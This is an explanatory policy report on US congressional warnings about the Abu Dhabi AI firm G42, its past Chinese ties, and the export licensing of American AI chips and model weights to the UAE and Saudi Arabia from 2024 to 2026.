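# Warnings in the US Congress about G42 and the sale of AI chips and models to the Gulf

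## The committee, the company and the export rules

Group 42 Holding (G42) is an artificial intelligence company in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It buys American AI chips and runs data centres, and Microsoft is a shareholder. Since January 2024, members of the US Congress have warned that chips and AI models sold to G42 and other buyers in the Gulf could end up serving China. Many of these warnings have come from a House committee that has no authority over the sales. G42 and Microsoft say that G42 has broken with its former Chinese partners. Officials under Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have defended the sales as a way to tie the Gulf to American technology before China ties it to Chinese technology.

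### The Select Committee

The House created a select committee on America's strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, or CCP (the Select Committee), on 10 January 2023, a few days after Republicans took control of the chamber. The vote was 365 to 65, according to Mondaq's *What to Expect From the House Select Committee on China*, so most Democrats supported it. The committee has seats for 13 Republicans and 11 Democrats. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, chaired it until he left Congress in April 2024, and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, has chaired it since. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was its senior Democrat, or "ranking member", until January 2026, when Ro Khanna of California took over.

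The House resolution *H. Res. 11* (2023) limits the Select Committee on the CCP to investigating China's progress and recommending policy. Unlike most House committees, which write and amend bills, it has no authority to act on any bill. Under its *Rules of the Select Committee*, the chair alone can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The minority party has its own staff and can call at least one witness to a hearing. A committee report needs a majority vote at a meeting, and members who disagree can publish their dissent. The rules don't require a vote for a letter from the chairman, so a letter may represent only his views and those of his staff.

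The committee also has no part in export licensing, so when Gallagher wanted the government to act against G42 in January 2024, he had to ask. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) shows that he urged the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, to examine whether the company belonged on a trade blacklist, a request she was free to refuse.

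The committee can embarrass companies, publish documents and pass ideas to the committees that write laws. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*, China policy specialists Rush Doshi and Michael Wessel credit it with pushing early for limits on American investment in China and for the BIOSECURE Act, a measure against Chinese biotechnology firms. They also concede the usual complaint that it overlaps with older committees such as Foreign Affairs and Armed Services.

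In *H. Res. 5* (2025), the House renewed the Select Committee on the CCP for the two-year Congress that is now ending, with all reports due by 31 December 2026. Democrats won the House in November 2026 and will decide in January whether to renew it again. Some Democrats on the Foreign Affairs Committee would let the select committee lapse. Doshi and Wessel want their party to keep it, with more attention to American industry, alliances and human rights. *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the select committee, argues for keeping it because of its bipartisan record and the competition with China in AI.

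### Who the critics are

"China hawk" is a loose label for a politician who sees China mainly as an adversary and would give up trade to slow its military and technical progress. Moolenaar fits the label well. In a statement from Speaker Johnson's office (2025), he called the Chinese Communist Party "the most significant national and economic security threat of our time". Gallagher held much the same view. Both men judge any sale to the Gulf by what China might get out of it.

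But the critics differ in their focus, as the questioning of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, showed in December 2026. Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls in that chamber, to answer for Nvidia chips smuggled into China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened with the damage to national security. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, raised the same damage but also wanted to know "why our government let him do that". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, also turned from the company to the administration. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he asked why officials had not shared their concerns with Nvidia or adopted new rules against smuggling.

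Democrats of this kind want tight controls, and some also object to President Trump's business ties in the Gulf, a concern that has little to do with China. A Republican chairman can share their worry about the chips without wanting to join that objection. The two parties do overlap on the controls themselves. In November 2026 Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, appealed to "traditional Republicans" to help put "ironclad export control legislation" into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, according to *Jeffries wants NDAA to include 'ironclad export control' with Jensen Huang back* (Parks, 2026).

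Members of Congress also compete over who gets to investigate. House Republicans let the Foreign Affairs and Select Committees question Huang in private and left out the Intelligence Committee, whose senior Democrat, Jim Himes, wanted to attend. Solender and Curi (2026) also report in *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* that Jeffries plans a new select committee on AI, so different people may be asking about Gulf chips by the spring.

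### G42

G42 was founded in 2018. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president and the country's national security adviser. In 2024 the Washington Institute, a think tank that studies the Middle East, described G42 as effectively the arm that carries out the UAE's national AI strategy. G42 has a joint venture with Abu Dhabi's national oil company and an agreement with one of the emirate's state holding companies.

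Because G42 is so close to the state, an American official with a complaint about the company can take it straight to the man responsible for Emirati security. But the official has no independent party on the Emirati side to rely on, because G42's chairman is also one of the people who would have to police it. The Washington Institute thought that action against the whole company would have been a "nonstarter" for the UAE, given G42's place in the national plan.

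G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, gave up American citizenship for Emirati citizenship. Before joining G42, he ran Pegasus, a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati firm accused of serious privacy breaches at home and abroad. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, an early 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites press reports that DarkMatter spied on journalists, activists and opponents of the government. DarkMatter broke up after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. American suspicion of G42 therefore has a source besides China, though the congressional letters focus on China.

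G42 is a holding company that does much of its business through subsidiaries. Core42 sells cloud computing, renting customers time on its computers over a network. Khazna builds and leases data centres, including those that Microsoft uses for AI in the UAE; G42 held 60 per cent of it when CSIS wrote. Other subsidiaries work in health care, data analysis, cybersecurity, satellites and energy. Some of G42's older links to China are in its health business. During the Covid-19 pandemic, G42 worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI on detecting the virus and with Sinopharm, a Chinese drug maker, on producing vaccines.

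The American private equity firm Silver Lake bought a minority stake in G42 for about $800 million in 2021, and Microsoft agreed in April 2024 to invest $1.5 billion. CSIS judged Microsoft's motive to be commercial, since the company wants to lead in AI cloud services worldwide and G42 gives it sites and customers. CSIS also heard in Abu Dhabi that G42 planned 10 to 100 times the data centre capacity in the Microsoft agreement, with other partners or alone. An assessment of the risk based only on the first shipments would therefore cover a small part of G42's plans.

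G42 is easily confused with MGX, an AI investment fund that it set up in 2024 with Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. Tahnoon chairs both. MGX was one of the first four equity investors in Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres in the United States for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Emirati firms are therefore investing in American AI as well as buying American chips.

### Licences and the Entity List

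The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether a chip may be exported to Abu Dhabi. BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including the UAE, largely to stop Chinese buyers from getting the chips through a third country. The Gulf deals of 2025 and 2026 and a July 2026 rule added to that system.

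The seller, not the foreign buyer, applies for the licence. It tells BIS what it wants to ship, in what quantity, to whom and for what use. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and then approves the application, refuses it, or approves it with conditions. Much of the bargaining is over these conditions, which can limit who may use the chips, set security standards for the building and its networks, and require regular reports. The American rules still apply after delivery. An owner in the UAE may need a new licence to send a chip on to a third country, and would need one to send it to China.

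The Entity List is a public list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled American goods without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Officials from several departments can add a name by majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei is on the list. Gallagher's request was serious because a listing would have threatened G42's supply of American chips and most of its work with American technology companies.

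BIS can also act less publicly by sending a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. Officials can suspect a company before BIS uses these tools against it, as happened with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips and that American officials suspect of passing them to China. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. It says this was its own choice, since Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and no "is informed" letter covered it. Gioino reports that Scott, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has now told Commerce to preserve its records and has had to ask for a list of every such letter since January 2025.

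Chips fall under these rules because they are the scarcest ingredient of advanced AI. Developers train the strongest models on tens of thousands of specialised processors at once, and China cannot yet make comparable ones in similar numbers. The same processors can serve weapons research, hacking or mass surveillance as readily as a chatbot. But the Biden administration reckoned, according to CSIS, that countries courted by both the United States and China would accept strict conditions to get the better American product, and that refusing outright to sell would leave the market to Chinese suppliers. This is still the main argument for selling to the Gulf.

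Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, raise a similar concern, because whoever has them can run the model without paying to train it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put export controls on the weights of the most capable closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. After that, the main protections for weights on Gulf servers were the conditions in chip licences and the developers' own security.

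### Three ways the technology could reach China

People arguing about G42 often treat three different dangers as one. Each danger needs different safeguards, and evidence about one may be irrelevant to the others.

The simplest danger is diversion, which means moving a chip to a place or user that American rules forbid. For example, a trader in Dubai might buy servers for a local data centre, relabel the crates and ship them to Shenzhen. Diversion of Nvidia chips does happen. Huang began his December interview with a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had diverted nothing to China. By the end, according to Meeks, he had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone there. The case ran through Singapore, however, and is not evidence about G42. Diversion is the danger that physical inspections address, along with the location checks that the Chip Security Act,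 a bill before Congress, would require.

Remote access lets a customer use chips without moving them. A Shanghai start-up could open an account with a cloud company in Abu Dhabi, perhaps through a subsidiary in a third country, and train its model there for three months. An inspector who counted the chips afterwards would find none missing. CSIS lists this among the main risks of large exports to the UAE, because securing the hardware does not guarantee who uses its computing power. The useful safeguards are checks on who the customer is and who owns it, records of large training jobs, and a licence that specifies whom the operator may serve. All of them depend on the operator being honest or on someone being able to audit it.

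China could obtain an American model by stealing its weights, even if the data centre had no Chinese customers and no chips went missing. If an American developer puts a closed model on servers in Abu Dhabi to serve users in the region faster, a hacker or an employee with the right password could copy the weights and send them to China, where others could run the model on whatever chips they have. Stolen weights, unlike a stolen chip, can be copied without limit, and nobody can recall them. The CSIS authors toured a G42 data centre in late 2024. Representatives of G42 and Microsoft told them that its security matched normal American commercial standards, and the authors found nothing to contradict this. But they doubted whether commercial standards would hold against a state's hackers as models grow more capable, and they had the same doubt about data centres in the United States.

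## The 2024 warnings about G42 and the answers to them

Most of Congress's objections to G42 in 2024 concerned the company's past. Gallagher set them out in his letter to Raimondo of 3 January, in which he asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 and 13 named subsidiaries and affiliates for the Entity List. He asked for a detailed explanation by 2 February if the department decided not to list any of them. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) published the letter with its footnotes, which cite press reports for many of the charges. For others, Gallagher cited only unidentified "documents reviewed by the Committee".

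### Gallagher's charges

The broadest charge was that Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, ran or belonged to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that helped China's military and its human rights abuses. For this, Gallagher relied on the unidentified documents and on The Wire China, a news outlet that had searched corporate records in late 2023. It found that Pegasus, the DarkMatter subsidiary that Xiao used to run, opened a Beijing company in 2015 with Xiao as executive director. Two years later, Pegasus agreed to develop "smart city" and public safety technology with Huawei. G42 later opened two Chinese subsidiaries and invested in HeyGears, a 3D printing firm in Guangzhou where Xiao was vice chairman. Gallagher's list includes all three companies, as well as Yeecall, a Beijing firm whose technology went into ToTok, a messaging app that the Emirati government used for spying.

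These records are the letter's strongest evidence, but they don't prove the charge. They show that Xiao did business in China, some of it in surveillance technology. The Wire China could not tell what the Beijing company did. Gallagher also pointed out that the State Department had fined former American employees of DarkMatter under the law on arms exports, while BIS had done nothing about the company. That is a fair complaint about DarkMatter, but the company's known spying was for the UAE, not China.

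On Huawei, Gallagher cited a *New York Times* article of 27 November 2023. According to Fortune (2023), the article relied on government officials speaking on background, who said that Huawei had provided G42's technology infrastructure. Their anonymity matters little, because Xiao soon confirmed that G42 bought from Huawei. Gallagher also worried that Huawei could use a partner like G42 to get advanced hardware and cloud computing that American rules denied it, but he gave no example of this happening.

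The charge about BGI, G42's partner in Covid testing, was also only partly sourced. In March 2023 BIS put BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List because their genetic data might help the Chinese government with surveillance. Gallagher had press reports for both the partnership and the listing, but no source for his prediction that G42's computers would help BGI exploit data it had collected from Americans.

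His research charges depend on longer chains of association. In June 2023 G42 signed a partnership with Petuum, an American AI company with roots in Carnegie Mellon University. The Chinese technology company Tencent, which runs laboratories jointly with Huawei, was an early investor in Petuum. Xiao and Petuum's founder, Eric Xing, both held leadership posts at an Abu Dhabi university that works with Chinese universities that are under American export controls. Gallagher asked BIS to find out whether anyone had passed technology through these connections, but did not claim that anyone had.

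The last chain runs through Song-Chun Zhu, who directed an AI centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, and left in 2020 to found a state-backed AI institute in Beijing. Gallagher had two published sources on Zhu. Tatlow (2023) reported in *HOW THE U.S. FUNDED CHINA'S AI AMBITIONS* that research led by Zhu had received at least $30 million in federal grants, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had studied the Beijing institute and its open pursuit of human-level AI. When the Select Committee on the CCP announced the letter, it said that Zhu "stole" American research, which Gallagher's letter itself does not say.

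To connect Zhu to G42, Gallagher cited joint research with a G42 subsidiary, the Inception Institute, and called Zhu a lead research collaborator of DarkMatter. The DarkMatter link may be a case of mistaken identity. In 2022 AVCJ, a trade publication on Asian private equity, reported that Zhu had founded a Chinese company called Dmai, "also known as Dark Matter AI", which had raised money from funds belonging to the city of Guangzhou. Gallagher's list includes a "DarkMatter AI Technology (Guangzhou)" and four more Chinese companies with DarkMatter in their names. If the Guangzhou company is Zhu's, it may be unrelated to the Emirati spyware firm, despite the name. This is an inference from the names, and the committee may have documents that connect the two. Without such documents, up to five of the 13 affiliates are doubtful.

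Gallagher argued in the letter that G42's connections made the transfer of American chips or models to China through the company likely enough to justify a listing. He did not identify a chip or model that had reached China this way.

If Commerce replied to him, the reply does not seem to have become public. The department did not respond when The Washington Times (2024) asked about the letter that January. It did not put G42 on the Entity List, and since July 2026 G42 has not needed a licence for American chips.

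### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

G42 had started to change course before Gallagher wrote. In December 2023, days after the *New York Times* article, Xiao told the *Financial Times* that the company would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers. *‘We cannot work with both sides’* (Confino 2023) reports that Huawei had sold G42 servers and other data centre equipment, purchases that G42 would now phase out. Xiao presented this as a business decision. He said G42 could not deepen its American partnerships and keep its Chinese ones, and that he did not think the Chinese were the leaders in AI anyway.

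G42 answered Gallagher on 11 January 2024, according to AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024). In its *Statement on the New York Times article*, the company "categorically" denied the alleged connections to the Chinese government and its military industry. It called partnerships with Chinese companies standard practice in the technology business, and said that since 2022 its strategy in advanced technology had been to align with American partners and not to engage with Chinese companies. The statement is a few paragraphs long and does not address the charges individually.

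The claim about 2022 is hard to reconcile with other evidence. G42 was still winding down its Huawei purchases at the end of 2023, and its investment fund, 42X, had bought a $100 million stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, earlier that year. G42 could fairly reply that replacing a data centre's equipment takes time, and that owning shares in a social media company differs from building technology with it. Even so, the break can at most have begun in 2022.

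G42 said in February 2024 that it had sold its Chinese investments. Gallagher was "glad", according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024), but added that there is no such thing as a private company in China. In July Bloomberg reported that Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company, was taking over management of 42X, which had stakes in units of ByteDance and other Chinese technology companies. Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, also oversees Lunate. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security FOR SALE*, a 2026 staff report aimed mainly at the Trump family's business with the UAE, treats the transfer as an attempt to hide G42's ties to Beijing.

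That reading goes beyond the evidence. Bloomberg found out about the transfer within months, and G42 may well have given up the stakes, as it said, though they appear to have moved from one of Tahnoon's companies to another. Owning a share in ByteDance doesn't give anyone in China access to a chip in Abu Dhabi, so the episode matters less for security than for how much to trust a claim to have divested.

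The removal of Huawei's equipment matters more, and the American government had its own source on this. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* account of Jonny Gannon, a CIA officer who went to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to judge whether Tahnoon could be trusted with advanced American technology. G42 later removed Huawei equipment from its systems, and Tahnoon agreed to outside compliance checks. Gannon also became close to Tahnoon and Xiao. When American intelligence picked up possible problems with G42's Chinese links, he reportedly hinted at them so that the Emiratis could fix them.

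The executive branch saw much more of G42 than Congress did. But the officer sent to assess the company was also helping it pass the assessment, and since leaving the CIA he has helped American companies meet Emirati officials. No inspection report on the Huawei equipment appears to be public.

### Microsoft's $1.5 billion

Microsoft announced its investment on 15 April 2024, after consulting both governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was to join G42's board, and G42 would run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In the first of the agreement's two phases, Microsoft would restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to G42. The second, still under negotiation that summer, would involve export-controlled chips and model weights.

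American officials and Microsoft described the deal differently that spring. Alper and Bing (2024) recall in *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal* that Raimondo said it did not authorise the transfer of AI models, or of processors for developing AI applications, to G42. Smith said in May that it could eventually involve sophisticated chips and tools. Both statements can be true, because the agreement itself did not license anything. Microsoft would still need permission from BIS for chips, but not for model weights. In July 2024, as Alper and Bing noted, no rule stopped an American company from selling a closed model to almost anyone in the world. Members of Congress therefore had more reason to worry about the models in the second phase than about the chips, which BIS could still refuse.

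The White House liked Microsoft's investment because it gave G42 an alternative to Huawei, the Chinese supplier. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" in June 2024, according to *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024). He said that the United States wants "trusted digital infrastructure" in countries where it has a strong military or economic presence. The administration had held Microsoft back until G42 made several concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei's equipment from its networks, according to *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

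This is a good argument against Gallagher's proposal. If Commerce had listed G42, the company would have had little choice but to keep buying from Huawei. But the argument leaves open what would happen to American technology once it arrived. The Microsoft deal depended on G42's promise to separate from China, and Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon officials doubted the company would do so completely.

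### The July 2024 letter and the cancelled visit

Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, wrote to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, about the second phase in a letter dated 10 July (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). By then nobody was asking for a blacklist. *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024), which Moolenaar's committee released the next day, conceded that the deal "could be very positive for America".

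The two chairmen wanted three things from Sullivan. The first was a formal assessment by the National Intelligence Council, which brings together the views of the American intelligence agencies. It would cover G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party, army and state, and the risk that technology, including know-how as well as hardware, would reach China through the partnership. Congress was to see the results before G42 received any technology, services or research. Second, the chairmen wanted much stronger safeguards for the second phase than for the first, but they did not specify them. Third, they wanted Congress to help write the rules on who could receive American chips and model weights, because there were almost no rules on weights at the time.

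McCaul and Moolenaar's letter offered thinner evidence than Gallagher's. They wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, some of which were working to evade American sanctions and export controls. That would be more serious than anything in Gallagher's January letter, but they gave no names or source. They also cited talks on AI cooperation between the UAE's president and Xi Jinping in Beijing, which they dated to July, although the Chinese news report in their footnote is from 30 May. Days later, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party acknowledged in *Microsoft/G42 AI Partnership EXPLAINED* (2024) that G42 had announced a break with some problematic Chinese entities. The committee placed this after its own inquiry, which fits the February sale, but Xiao had announced the end of Chinese hardware a month before Gallagher's letter.

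Select Committee staff from both parties planned to question G42 in person during a trip to the Gulf on 16 to 19 July. The staff met Saudi officials, but the meetings with G42 did not happen. A committee spokesperson told Alper, of Reuters, that the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, had "personally intervened" to stop the G42 meetings and had cited the letter to Sullivan. The Emirati embassy blamed a "miscommunication". It said that it had learned of the delegation only shortly before the planned visit and that it had briefed the committee regularly.

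The meetings were undisputedly cancelled, but the account of the ambassador's motive comes from one unnamed person on the committee's side, whom others had briefed. The committee spokesperson said the refusal had increased the committee's concerns. After reading a hostile letter, a government may refuse to meet its senders even if it has nothing to hide, so the cancellation is poor evidence about G42. Because of the cancellation, the staff lost a chance to question the company directly.

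It is not publicly known whether Congress ever received the assessment. Sullivan's office answered the request by saying it was in regular dialogue with members. Axios reported that the government had approved the export of advanced AI chips to the UAE under the Microsoft deal by early January 2025. Moolenaar wrote to Commerce about G42 that week and did not mention an assessment, though he could have received a classified one without any public record of it.

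### The conditions of January 2025

In a letter dated 2 January 2025, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, supported the worldwide rule that the Biden administration was about to issue on exports of advanced chips and closed model weights (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025). They asked for two further conditions. The first would bar exports of advanced American chips to any country that houses a Chinese military base, or regularly hosts Chinese forces or intelligence capabilities under a similar arrangement. The second would restrict access to the weights of closed models with both military and civilian uses for any country that hosts Huawei cloud computing infrastructure.

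Both conditions apply to countries, so G42 could have cut every Chinese tie and still lost its chips because of something the Emirati government or another Emirati company had done. The base condition in particular might have ruled out the UAE. In 2021 the Biden administration pressed the country to halt a Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi that American officials suspected had a military purpose, and intelligence leaked in 2023 suggested that construction had continued, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. Middle East Eye later reported an American intelligence assessment that a base in the UAE had hosted Chinese military personnel. As for Huawei's cloud, CSIS advised American officials to ask what the Emirati government was doing about Chinese ties at technology companies other than G42.

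The published rule put the UAE in a middle tier of countries that could buy chips up to a cap, according to the Senate Banking Democrats. The letter showed how far the committee's position had moved in a year. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi still had "serious concerns" about the Microsoft deal and the UAE's ties to China. They agreed with the administration that demand for American AI could "pry both companies and countries out of Beijing's orbit", but they wanted more in return for access to it.

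### The missile report and the argument from past ties

The most serious allegation against G42 came out only in October 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that American intelligence agencies had obtained information in 2022 that G42 had given technology to Huawei. According to that information, the technology had then helped China extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Middle East Eye's summary of the story said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight. American officials believed the technology would give Chinese fighters more time to target American ones in a war over Taiwan.

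All of this rests on unnamed sources describing intelligence that nobody outside government can examine. FDD wants the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE, but even it calls G42's part unconfirmed. The *Financial Times* found it unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. The intelligence also dates from before G42 announced its break with Chinese suppliers. The Senate Banking Democrats wrote that G42 had provided "U.S. technology", but the headline of the article they cite refers to "UAE technology". If the headline is right, the report isn't evidence that G42 has leaked American technology.

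If the report is accurate, though, G42's dealings with Huawei improved a weapon meant for use against American pilots, which is worse than anything in Gallagher's letter. The letter described only associations that might lead to harm. The report would also weaken G42's defence that its Chinese partnerships were ordinary commerce, because even an ordinary sale to Huawei could have had this result without G42 knowing.

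In arguing that G42's past helps predict what it will do with American chips, critics can point out that the same people are in charge. Tahnoon and Xiao built the Chinese partnerships, then ended them under American pressure and in return for access to American technology. Because their reasons were commercial, they could resume the partnerships if their commercial interests changed. The stakes that moved to Lunate suggest they didn't want to give up everything.

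But those reasons now favour the United States. In 2020 G42 had little to lose by working with Huawei and BGI. Today its business depends on American chips and on Microsoft, and it could lose both if Washington caught it passing chips or models to China. Its past dealings were also mostly open and, as far as anyone has shown, legal, so they are weak evidence that it would break a licence in secret. The incentive will last only as long as American technology is clearly better and Washington is willing to sell it. Xiao's remark that the Chinese were not the leaders in AI implies that he might choose differently if they were.

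A sincere break between G42 and its Chinese partners would protect best against the danger Gallagher stressed, that G42 itself would hand them technology. It would do much less to prevent disguised remote access or the theft of model weights, since neither needs G42's consent. Preventing those depends on the terms of the sale and whether anyone enforces them.

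## The Gulf chip deals of 2025 and 2026: objections and defence

The Trump administration set the terms of the Gulf sales in three steps. It agreed a framework with the UAE in May 2025, issued export licences to Gulf companies that November, and in July 2026 exempted chosen buyers in the UAE from chip licensing. Far fewer chips arrived than had been announced.

### The framework and the first licences

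During his visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, Trump said that the United States and the UAE would "create a path" for the UAE to buy some of the most advanced American chips, KVIA reported. The terms then under negotiation would let the UAE import 500,000 top chips a year until 2027, according to Fortune (2025). One fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. The plans included a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Part of it is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI (G42, 2025).

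In Saudi Arabia the main buyer was Humain, a state-backed AI company, which announced plans to buy 600,000 chips over three years. But chip exports to both Saudi Arabia and the UAE still needed licences under Biden-era rules, and these came slowly. The first approvals for the UAE reportedly covered only American companies. G42 responded that it could safely house and own the chips itself, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

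In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for G42 and the same number for Humain. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that this is enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, a fiftieth of the planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year. The UAE Embassy says advanced chips arrived in May 2026, and only a "first batch" had reached G42 by July.

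According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Just Security reports that licence terms also limited Chinese remote access to data centres in the UAE, and that Commerce withheld approval until it had pressed the Emiratis to make the investments they had promised.

In February 2026, G42 also announced plans to log activity on its American chips, keep regulated computers separate from others, and track their use cryptographically. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told a House Foreign Affairs hearing that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would show American officials whether anyone was misusing the chips. He called it "unprecedented", according to MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced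 AI chips* (2026).

It is unclear how much of this system exists. In April the State Department described G42's secure computing environment as operational, but wrote that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The Emirati embassy has since said that the common operating picture already gives American partners continuous visibility. The Senate Banking Democrats object that G42 is helping to write the standards for its own purchases. The system could still be useful, but only if American officials could check its records against something G42 doesn't control.

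### What members of Congress asked for

Opening a Select Committee hearing in June 2025, Moolenaar called for location verification on advanced chips and for American companies to alert the government when they detect diversion (U.S. Congress, 2025). A Gulf sale could meet both of these safeguards. He had taken a similar position that January, when he and Krishnamoorthi accepted that chip sales could draw countries away from Beijing.

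Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote the GAIN AI Act with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would make chip companies offer advanced chips to American businesses before exporting them to countries of concern, which her office says include the UAE. The Senate passed a version in October 2025 as an amendment to the NDAA. The rule would not forbid Gulf orders, but it could delay them for a long time when chips are scarce. Warren and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, also sought an investigation into whether Trump officials were profiting from foreign cryptocurrency deals.

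None of these proposals would ban chip sales to the Gulf. The members disagreed about what conditions the sales should carry and whether to trust the people negotiating them.

### The rule of 10 July 2026

BIS sorts countries into groups that help decide which exports need a licence. Until July the UAE was in group D:3, which reflects concern about chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, which reflects concern about missiles. D:4 mattered for AI because, although the rules require a licence to export the most powerful chips anywhere, BIS enforces this only for some country groups, including D:4, and for companies whose base or owner is in certain countries, such as China.

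*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a new rule in the Federal Register, removes the UAE from both D groups and adds it to A:5, a group of close partners that includes South Korea and many European states. That change alone would have ended enforcement of chip licences for most buyers in the UAE, so BIS kept a licence requirement specifically for the UAE and exempted a list of approved buyers.

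| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Sensitive military, space and industrial goods | When approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Eligible for a licence exception | No set date |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | Not eligible for that exception | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Eligible for a licence exception | No set date |
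| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS intends to "favorably review" applications | Not eligible for that exception | Does not apply |
| Other companies | Licence needed unless BIS approves them | Not eligible unless BIS approves them | Does not apply |

A chip can go without a licence only if its final recipient and every end user are on the list. G42 can't use its approval to supply an unapproved local company, and the restrictions on dangerous uses and blacklisted buyers still apply. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, correctly objects to reports that the rule made controlled goods licence-free for the whole UAE, since BIS must approve recipients by name. But the approved recipients include G42, the company Congress had been worrying about. Approved companies also face no cap on how many chips they can buy, The Edge Singapore reported. In February Helberg had told the House that he knew of no plans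 to go beyond the 500,000 a year.

Companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS normally also consults the Defense and Energy Departments on licences, but the new procedure doesn't require this. In 2024 some of the officials who doubted G42's break with China worked at the Defense Department.

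The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS expects them to become US companies by that date, and if they don't, they will have to apply to stay on the list. The rule doesn't define a US company, so BIS has considerable discretion in deciding whether they have become one. The expiry would not bring back any chips already delivered.

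Bloomberg reported on 4 September that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Another possibility was setting up a new company in the United States. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that G42 had made no final decision. G42 would not comment on confidential discussions.

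### The Trump family's business with Sheikh Tahnoon

Warren attacked the rule on the day BIS announced it. In *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (Warren, 2026), she called it a "corrupt deal" and demanded testimony from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler. She mentioned the danger that chips could be diverted to China, but she focused on World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons launched in 2024 with Steve Witkoff, now Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons.

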